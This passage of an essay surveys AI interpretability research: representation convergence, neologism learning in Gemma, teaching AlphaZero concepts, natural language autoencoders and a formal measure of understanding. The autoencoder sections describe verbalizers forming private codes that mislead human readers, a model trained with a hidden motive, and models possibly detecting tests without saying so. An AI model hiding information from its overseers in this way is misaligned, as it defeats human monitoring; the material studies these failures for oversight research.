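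(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the two sets of neighbors of pair *i*. Better language models had higher scores.

### What the newer evidence shows

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Measures that compare all the distances at once give higher scores to networks with more dimensions. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and measured how high the scores got by chance.

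After the correction, the correlation between one of the global measures and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart the items are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement about neighbors. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their 10 nearest neighbors in a collection of 1,024 pairs, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model can match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both matches are reasonable.

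Agreement between models of the same kind persisted as the collection grew. Agreement between image and language models also persisted when *k* grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues infer that image and language models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently.

Other researchers dispute parts of this. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in a collection by the shortest possible network of connections. More capable models increasingly agreed on these connections, which suggested that convergence goes beyond close neighbors. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared connections joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier one. They also attributed the drop in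 large collections at least partly to a stricter test, because the ten nearest neighbors are much closer there. They showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend from the global measures, too. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

A more philosophical objection is that similar arrangements may not mean the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what determines a representation's content.

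Explanation depends on whether models share concepts with people, and agreement among models is at best indirect evidence that they do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) directly compared more than 40 language models with human judgments about 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models captured the boundaries of the categories but missed people's judgments of how typical each item is. For example, people generally consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A reader could therefore trust a statement that a model had detected a bird, but might be misled by a statement that it had found something very birdlike.

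If people and models fully converged, all agents could interpret any term that one of them could, which would ease Cope and McBurney's second difficulty. But people haven't converged with one another either. Marti and colleagues found at least five distinct concepts behind every animal word they tested. The evidence supports using broad categories with some confidence, but it gives much less support to finer distinctions, which explanations often need.

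### An argument against waiting for convergence

In a 2025 paper arguing for new vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts won't close by itself. Models still react to things that people can't make sense of, such as a meaningless word in a prompt that drastically changes the response, although the authors accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow as models approached human ability. They expect it to widen as models surpass people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do things beyond their ability. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised experts. They suspect the move reflected a general pattern that human players had not thought of.

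The first argument shows that there is a gap now, but it may not last. The second is more persuasive, but superhuman performance doesn't always require unfamiliar concepts, since a program could also win by calculating further ahead with familiar ones. Finding out which explanation is right would require looking inside the program.

Their alternative is to coin new words, or neologisms, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. They give several reasons:

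- A word can refer briefly to something that would otherwise take a paragraph to describe. People would find it tedious to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.
- Words combine with other words, so someone who learns a new one can use it in many sentences.
- The words that survive in a language tend to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. An explanation needs a similar balance.
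- A new word discourages people from assuming too much. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked how positive or negative a text was and called it the "sentiment neuron." An unfamiliar name would have reminded readers that the neuron may not match what people mean by sentiment.

The obvious objection is that existing words are enough, since people can combine them to describe new things. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may be possible for any concept, though it may be long and awkward. This makes their case weaker than their title suggests. If they are right, new words are very convenient but not strictly necessary.

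They also acknowledge that having a name for a concept isn't the same as understanding it. A new word can succeed only if the concept is close enough to what the learner already knows that she can grasp it with some help.

### Teaching a model a new word

In their first demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues taught a Gemma model a word for the answers that Gemma rated highly. The model wrote effusively when asked for an answer that was "extremely" this word, and it refused to give a tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. Gemma's ratings of the two kinds of answers differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

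Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the approach more thoroughly in October 2025 with Gemma 3 4B. It works like this:

1. They freeze all the model's existing parameters.
2. They add one word to its vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding.
3. They add a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer" to ordinary questions. Each question comes with one answer that has the desired property and another that doesn't.
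4. They adjust only the new embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers with the property.
5. They ask the model what the new word means, either by requesting synonyms or through a questionnaire.
6. They put the synonym or description in the new word's place and check whether the model behaves the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

Because everything else stays frozen, the model works exactly as before whenever nobody uses the new word.

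They trained words for seven properties, using 700 questions for each, and tested them on 100 other questions. To put the results on a common scale, they calculated how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each wording closed:

(score with the wording − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single-sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening answers to about two sentences.

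| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

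The new words worked very well for every property except long answers. The long descriptions that the researchers got from Gemma did nearly as well on average, which is surprising because Gemma had learned only from examples, with no descriptions of the properties.

To produce those descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one prompt. Gemini may have picked up some properties from the style of the answers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like," which Gemma may have used more often while answering the questions.

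Single-word synonyms did much worse. The first synonym closed 25% of the gap on average, but that includes "single-sentence," where "statement" closed 86%. The average for the other six properties is 15%. Many of the synonyms probably come from the embedding each new word started with. The words for flattering answers and frequent use of "like" both started with the embedding of "single," and Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique," "unrivaled," "solitary" and "lone."

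### Words that only machines understand

Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description has the right effect on the model, not whether it informs a person. For example, the description for wrong answers calls for random words, misspellings and strings of characters, in a tone that is either enthusiastic and confused or unhelpful and brief. It made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training examples, but a person reading it would expect gibberish, when the property it was meant to describe was being incorrect.

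In an informal experiment with a more striking result, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word they had trained for single-sentence answers. One of its suggestions was the ordinary English word "lack." When they asked for "a lack answer," the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap by the measure used in the table. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and then wrote "Repeat."

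"Lack" also worked in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. When the researchers asked it for "lack" answers, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that produces the same behavior in machines as another word, even though people see the two as unrelated. Google makes both models, so similar training may explain why the word worked in both. Still, the result shows that a word can have a consistent meaning across two models that it doesn't have in English.

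Plug-in evaluation is a clear way to test whether a machine can interpret a term. If the explainee is a machine, it partly eases Cope and McBurney's first difficulty. It doesn't help with human readers, because "lack" passes the test fairly well and few people would guess what it does. To find out whether people can interpret a term, a researcher would have to show them the descriptions and ask them to predict the model's answers, which these experiments didn't do.

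People already understand all seven properties, so they can check the descriptions. But we can't tell from these properties whether the method can convey a concept that people lack.

In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept by training a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this property. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. The new word gave the researchers control over the property, but they didn't test whether it helped anyone understand why Gemini assigns an answer a high probability.

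### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. Earlier research had found traces of human concepts, such as king safety, in chess programs. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Schut's team instead looked for concepts that were new to people but still teachable. The team developed one process for finding such concepts in AlphaZero and another for teaching them to players.

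Their students were four top grandmasters who had each won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess. Hewitt and colleagues report that the teaching succeeded with all four, and conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable. Been Kim is an author of both papers, so this assessment is not independent.

The result supports the claim that a superhuman program can have concepts that experts lack, and it shows that people can learn some of them. But four people are a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues chose champions because they were the most likely to understand AlphaZero's strategies. An ordinary club player might learn nothing from the same lessons. Because the concepts were selected for being teachable, the study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

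Chess also makes teaching unusually easy to check, because a strong program can evaluate a player's moves. But a player who finds the right moves may still have learned a different rule from the one AlphaZero uses, if both rules lead to the same moves in the positions she sees. In medicine or lending, it would often be harder to tell whether a student had learned the machine's concept or a plausible substitute.

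Of all these approaches, teaching does the most to ease Cope and McBurney's second difficulty, because it can help people interpret a domain they couldn't interpret before. But it doesn't provide a formal procedure for the first difficulty. A teacher still has to test her students, and the lessons could reverse the result. Teaching also takes time that many explainees don't have. A chess champion has good reason to study a new concept from AlphaZero, but an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan is unlikely to take a course to understand the explanation.

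## Does using ordinary language as the domain solve the problem?

Nearly everyone who wants an explanation already knows a language, and language can describe things that nobody thought to put on a list of concepts. English therefore looks like the most general interpretable domain available, at least for people who read it.

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's activations in English. Its announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders, whereas the new method "does speak for itself."

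### How the method works

The two networks in a natural language autoencoder are the verbalizer, which writes the text, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from it. Both start as copies of the language model that researchers want to explain (the target model). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the steps:

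1. The target model reads some text. The researchers record its activation *h* at one position in the text and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network, and rescale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one point in the prompt, *h* (multiplied by a constant) takes the place of the numbers that would normally represent a word.
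3. The verbalizer writes an explanation *z*, which consists of four or five short passages.
4. The reconstructor reads *z* inside another fixed prompt. It has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. A learned formula, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, converts its last activation into an estimate of *h*, written AR(*z*).

Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

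*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its parameters to bring AR(*z*) closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like the ones that led to the smallest errors.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

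FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing *h̄*, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. If guessing *h̄* gave a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

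### Where the readable English comes from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be "human-readable, or even to bear any semantic relation" to the activation. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

They keep the text readable in two ways. The first is a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets that broke off at random points. The verbalizer then learned to produce the summary from the activation where the snippet broke off, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This alone typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

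The second is a penalty for drifting away from the style of the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer's training maximizes

−‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The finished systems still write in short paragraphs with bold headings, as the summaries did.

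Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore chose a particular kind of English. They prompted Claude to write summaries focused on what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words, and to list the four or five most important features. They also suggested some types of feature, such as genre, grammar and repeated patterns. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer learns to describe activations from these summaries, which are Claude's guesses about what another model might represent.

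These guesses matter a lot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment with a system that started out making implausible claims. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal system but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing an explanation could change what the target model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it." Claude ended the second line with "rabbit." The explanation of Claude's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme.

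The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house," and "carrots" to "cheese." They put both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They then added a rescaled Δ to Claude's activation at the line break. When the edit was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

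Because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse," Δ might just have made Claude more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit added no mention of odd numbers. But the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

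### Invented details

The explanations also contain many false statements about the text the target model just read. One explanation of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket," which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details. False claims were usually at least related to the text.

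They also deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the pattern was noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this pattern might be expected to lower it.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split explanations into separate claims and check each one against the source text. For the four systems that Anthropic released for other companies' open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. In three systems that the researchers trained themselves, this share rose as reconstruction improved.

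These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a correct statement about what the target model is planning would count as unsupported if the source text didn't imply it.

The same explanations were also very informative. A language model that saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the source text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. In one example, the source gives the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart. The explanation gave three names, all wrong, but it conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name.

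### Which claims does reconstruction depend on?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined the released system for Qwen2.5-7B one claim at a time. A language model replaced a single claim in an explanation *z* with a false alternative and left everything else alone. Dingeto then measured the drop in the reconstruction score *r*, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect reconstruction:

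Δ*r* = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with one claim changed)

Explanations scored 0.84 on average, but reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. The figure ranged from 4.2% if a drop of 0.02 counted as dependence to 1.6% if the drop had to exceed 0.10.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to single claims. In a related check where the activation definitely contained a topic, his method recovered it only 28% of the time. Repetition may also hide some dependence. If an explanation mentions a rabbit ten times, changing one mention may have little effect.

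Dingeto also paraphrased whole explanations, which preserved 89% of the score, and hid their content words, which preserved only 4%. The score therefore depends heavily on the overall meaning but hardly at all on most of the details. In his view, the activation doesn't contain most of these details. The verbalizer adds them, and the reconstructor makes little use of them.

### Private codes

Dingeto found a different problem. He trained small models on stories that a program generated from a template, so he knew exactly which facts an activation could contain. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's description placed her at a market with a mirror, but the reconstruction score was still 0.94.

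| Word in the explanation | Word in the story | Drop in score when the word changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

Reconstruction depended more on three of the false words than on the true one. Dingeto recorded the activation before the story reached Mia's activity, so the activation couldn't contain that fact, and the word "paint" must have conveyed something else to the reconstructor.

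Dingeto calls such wording a private code. These codes appeared in all five standard training runs, even though the verbalizers had first learned correct descriptions.

To test whether the codes worked outside the pair, he replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's explanations. In the parts of the explanations that carried codes, the original reconstructor had depended on 53% to 89% of the claims, while the independent one depended on only 8% to 23%. The independent one still depended on true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at using explanations. An independent reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions gave nearly the same result.

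It is less clear whether the released systems use private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which they take as a sign that the systems hide little information in the wording. These checks would reveal a code that relied on phrasing or word order, but they could miss one like Dingeto's, because a French translation would still say that Mia is at a market.

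Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for such codes. Denamganaï tried this with two released systems. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another type of system recovered at least as much from the explanations as the original reconstructor did. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests that the original pair has some conventions of its own.

Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can rule out private conventions. Suppose a rule *s* swaps "forest" and "market" wherever they occur. The verbalizer's explanations now go through *s*, and a new reconstructor AR′ reverses the swap before reading them:

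AR′(*s*(*z*)) = AR(*s*⁻¹(*s*(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

Every estimate is the same as before, and so is every score, but a person reading the explanations gets the wrong location.

The proof doesn't show that a real system will make such a swap. The warm start and the penalty both push the verbalizer toward using words the way the summaries did. But the penalty gives only limited protection, because "market" can fit into a fluent sentence as well as "forest" can.

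### Identifying a state without describing it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a verbalizer's text can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does, even if the verbalizer uses no private codes.

An explanation of a model's internal state might have two clauses. The first is that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately," and the second is that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to estimate the state. In that case, researchers could delete the second clause, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. If the second clause does improve the estimate, training rewards it whether or not it is true.

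In another example, from an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active inside the model before it answered "Austin." When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento," which confirmed the feature's role.

"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would give both phrases the same score. Šekrst and Geld compare this to the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning. The length of a stick in Paris once fixed what "one meter" referred to, but "one meter" doesn't mean "the length of that stick."

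Denamganaï's experiments fit this argument well. Automated judges had to match the explanations to accounts of real conversations. In one task they had to find the right conversation, and in another they had to tell a true account from rivals with one or two altered claims. Denamganaï measured each judge's gain:

gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

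For Qwen2.5-7B, gains ranged from 58% to 74% on the first task. On the second task, a language model judge gained only 12% from reading the explanations, compared with about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

Those tasks concerned facts about the conversation. Denamganaï also tested a claim about the model's own processing, that a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear classifier could detect this from the activation, but the hint never appeared in the explanations. English has words for "the hint changed the answer," so a lack of vocabulary can't explain the omission.

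Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme, which could count as evidence against Šekrst and Geld. They reply that "mouse" led the reconstructor to a different activation, and that adding Δ to the model tested the activation's role. The reconstruction score had no part in that test. They also note that the "penalty" experiment leaves open whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or only a tendency toward certain outputs. On their argument, explanations can still be true, but a good reconstruction score is not enough reason to believe them.

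### Themes and corroboration

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept these limits. They recommend reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions in a text, and checking important findings with other methods.

Explanations in ordinary language have helped researchers find a problem in a model's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

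In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method that traces how features influence an output supported this.

Anthropic also tested the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is a clear improvement, although most of the audits still failed.

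Šekrst and Geld object that corroboration is missing where people need it most. Researchers can check the training data for the source of a language error, but if a model suspects it is being tested and doesn't mention it, no independent record of the suspicion exists.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this by making test prompts more realistic and by comparing tests with ordinary use. Signs of suspicion in the explanations changed in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state that responds to artificial wording or test format would behave the same way. The experiments are evidence that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they don't show that "suspicion" is the right word for it.

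They propose separating the part of an explanation that identifies a state from the part that describes its role. Researchers would test a sample of the role descriptions by changing the state and observing the model, and treat the rest as hypotheses. They would also report how often checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. This seems workable for a research team, but someone who receives only the finished text can't run these tests.

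### Changing the training

Some of the problems may come from the original training method rather than from the use of English. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) changed the method for Qwen3-8B. They fed activations from 28 layers into the verbalizer instead of from one, and added a weighted mix of activations from earlier in the text. At the end of training, they ran 50 extra rounds in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones.

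The extra rounds made the checkable claims much more accurate. But when Bazzani and Mossing applied the same kind of supervision throughout training, the explanations became vague. One source text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The basic system invented connections to Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago. The system with constant supervision wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation," which is accurate but could describe many other texts.

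The judge could check claims only against the source text and its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state earned no reward and no penalty, so this improvement doesn't address Šekrst and Geld's main concern.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training could make explanations less useful. After improving early on, the explanations became worse at mentioning plausible methods for solving math problems and at revealing when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. Still, the explanations sometimes revealed things that the model couldn't report directly. For almost every way of asking, Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period more accurately from the explanations than from the text.

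Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task because the usual loss can fail to reward useful information. For activations of length 1, the smallest possible average error for a given explanation is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the explanation could refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2. Training therefore has no reason to prefer "horizontal" to an empty explanation.

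Their version, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy could plausibly be either "up" or "right," the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose between them. In three models, this preserved much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims. But Lek and colleagues warn that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording.

Dingeto trains the target model instead, so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In the synthetic stories, the private codes disappeared, and new verbalizers stated the chosen facts almost perfectly. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% to 46% of the words a new verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without this training. Classifiers could then catch false claims about the chosen words, but they had no advantage for words outside the list. Someone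 must therefore choose the facts in advance, which brings back the fixed vocabulary that English was supposed to replace.

### Readable words and ordinary meanings

Choosing English as the interpretable domain determines which words an explanation may contain, but it doesn't guarantee concept alignment between the verbalizer and the reader. People can read the word "market" even if a verbalizer uses it as a code for something else. The word informs them correctly only if the verbalizer uses it in its ordinary sense and the statement containing it is true.

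The words in verbalizers' explanations often seem to have their ordinary meanings. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen." They added the activations for "king" and "woman," subtracted the one for "man," and gave the result to a verbalizer trained only on single activations. Across four released systems, 80% to 87% of the explanations contained the expected fourth word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one. For analogies where the third word's activation alone never produced the expected answer, the combined activation still produced it 77% to 82% of the time. This would be hard to explain if the verbalizers used most words as private codes.

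But these results are for single words with well-known relationships. They don't show that a phrase like "deciding to soften bad news" has its ordinary meaning when a verbalizer applies it to an activation.

An independent reader can reveal a code that only one pair of models shares, but a machine reader may share conventions with the verbalizer that people don't, as happened with the machine-only synonym "lack". Researchers therefore also need to compare what people take an explanation to mean with facts established by other means. They can check a statement about the source text against the text itself. To check a statement about what an activation does, they have to change the activation and see whether the model behaves as a person who read the explanation would expect.

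## Can an explanation be judged without fixing a domain?

One way to judge an explanation is by its effect on the reader, such as whether she can now predict what the model will do. Cope and McBurney want to judge every explanation by its effect. They count anything she observes as an explanation if it improves her understanding of the subject, whether it is a text, a diagram or an interactive program. Nobody has to certify its terms in advance, because terms she can't interpret won't improve her understanding.

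This proposal needs a definition of understanding that works regardless of the terms the explainer uses. Cope and McBurney offer a mathematical definition meant to apply to both people and machines.

### A measure of understanding

Their measure combines four views of what it is to understand something:

- Understanding is a feeling. You understand something if you feel that you grasp it.
- Understanding is compression, the ability to describe something briefly and accurately.
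- Understanding is performance, since information is not much good if you can't use it.
- Understanding is organization, which means relating information to other concepts you have.

Cope and McBurney accept that each view has problems, but they argue that if someone satisfies all four, it is hard to deny that she understands.

The mathematics relies on Kolmogorov complexity, or *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. The conditional version, *K*(*p* | *z*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *p* given *z* as input.

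An agent's understanding of a subject *p* is the product of five factors, each between 0 and 1:

understanding = self-report × compression × integration × use × share

| Factor | How to calculate it | View behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1 if the agent reports understanding *p*, otherwise 0 | Feeling |
| Compression | The shortest possible length of what the agent knows about *p*, divided by the length it actually takes up in the agent's memory | Compression |
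| Integration | tanh(*r* − 1), where *r* is the length of everything in memory that relates to *p*, divided by the length of the part that relates only to *p* | Organization |
| Use | A weighted sum of the agent's scores on fair tests of *p* | Performance |
| Share | (*K*(*p*) − *K*(*p* \| *z*)) / *K*(*p*), where *z* is the agent's whole memory | Compression, which requires accuracy as well as brevity |

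The function tanh turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1. Integration is 0 if everything the agent knows about *p* is unrelated to anything else. Suppose the shortest program for *p* has 1,000 bits, but 250 are enough if the program can read the agent's memory. The agent's share of the information about *p* is then 75%.

A test is fair if passing it takes both knowledge of *p* and the agent's own background knowledge. Suppose a patient is learning how a model grades arthritis. A fair question might require her to know that the model weighs bone spurs heavily, which she could learn from the explanation, and that "osteophyte" is another word for a bone spur, which she already knew. Cope and McBurney define this precisely using AIXI, an imaginary agent that draws perfect inferences from its observations and always chooses the best action. A test is fair if AIXI gets the best possible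 score after seeing both *p* and the background information, but scores zero after seeing only one or neither.

### A worked example

The effectiveness of an explanation is the explainee's understanding afterward minus her understanding before. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1 | 1 |
| Compression | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Integration | 0.4 | 0.6 |
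| Use | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The effectiveness is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. Multiplying several fractions gives a small number, so this may look low on a scale from −1 to 1, given how much the patient has learned.

Now suppose she learns just as much but says afterward that she doesn't understand. Her self-report is 0, so the product is 0 and the effectiveness is −0.02. By this measure the explanation did harm, even though she can now answer more questions about the model. This could easily happen to someone who has learned enough to notice how much she is missing.

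The self-report can also make an explanation look better than it was, and Cope and McBurney note that an explainee may overestimate how effective an explanation was. If a patient has all the knowledge in the "after" column but doubts herself, her understanding counts as 0. Reassuring her would raise it to 0.18, a bigger improvement than the explanation in the example achieved, without teaching her anything about the model. Reassurance wouldn't raise the score of someone who knows nothing, because her share is 0.

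If the factors were added, high confidence could compensate for ignorance. Multiplying them prevents this, but it also makes the whole score zero if any one factor is zero, however high the others are.

Integration can also fall when a person learns more about the model. If 150 units of a patient's memory relate to the model and 100 of those relate to nothing else, her integration is tanh(0.5), or 0.46. If she then learns another 50 units that relate only to the model, it falls to tanh(0.33), or 0.32.

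### Explanation games

Cope and McBurney use effectiveness to define an explanation game. An explainer and an explainee interact for a fixed number of steps, and both try to maximize effectiveness. Developers could use effectiveness as a reward for training a machine to explain. The result depends on when the game stops, since an explainer may start well and then say something confusing.

In this framework, an agent is an explainer only if it expects the effectiveness to be positive, and otherwise it is a deceiver. In the game, both sides are assumed to cooperate. Cope and McBurney say future work should question this assumption because participants may have conflicting aims. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) had already described a different game, in which the explainer may try to hide a good explanation. That game is closer to the position of a lender who would prefer applicants not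 to know how much a guarantor matters.

### Problems with the measure

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because neither *K* nor AIXI is computable. Cope and McBurney acknowledge this and call for substitutes. They also say that their definition of a fair test may include unfair tests or exclude fair ones.

The second worry seems justified. A test is fair only if AIXI scores exactly zero when it lacks the necessary information. A long multiple-choice exam would normally fail this condition, because someone who guesses usually gets a few answers right. The set of fair tests also depends on the explainee's background knowledge, so if an explanation also teaches her some background facts, the fair tests may differ before and after it.

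The weights cause another problem. Each test's weight is proportional to 2 to the power of −*K*, where *K* is the test's complexity, so each additional bit halves the weight. Cope and McBurney adapted this rule from the measure of machine intelligence in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score on the original measure depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones. A test of 100 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. Questions about a detailed subject would probably need programs longer than 100 bits, since the program has to contain the right answers. Because the formula doesn't divide by the highest possible total, even a perfect student could score close to zero. The values of 0.2 and 0.5 in the example are therefore unrealistically high.

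### Does a domain come back in?

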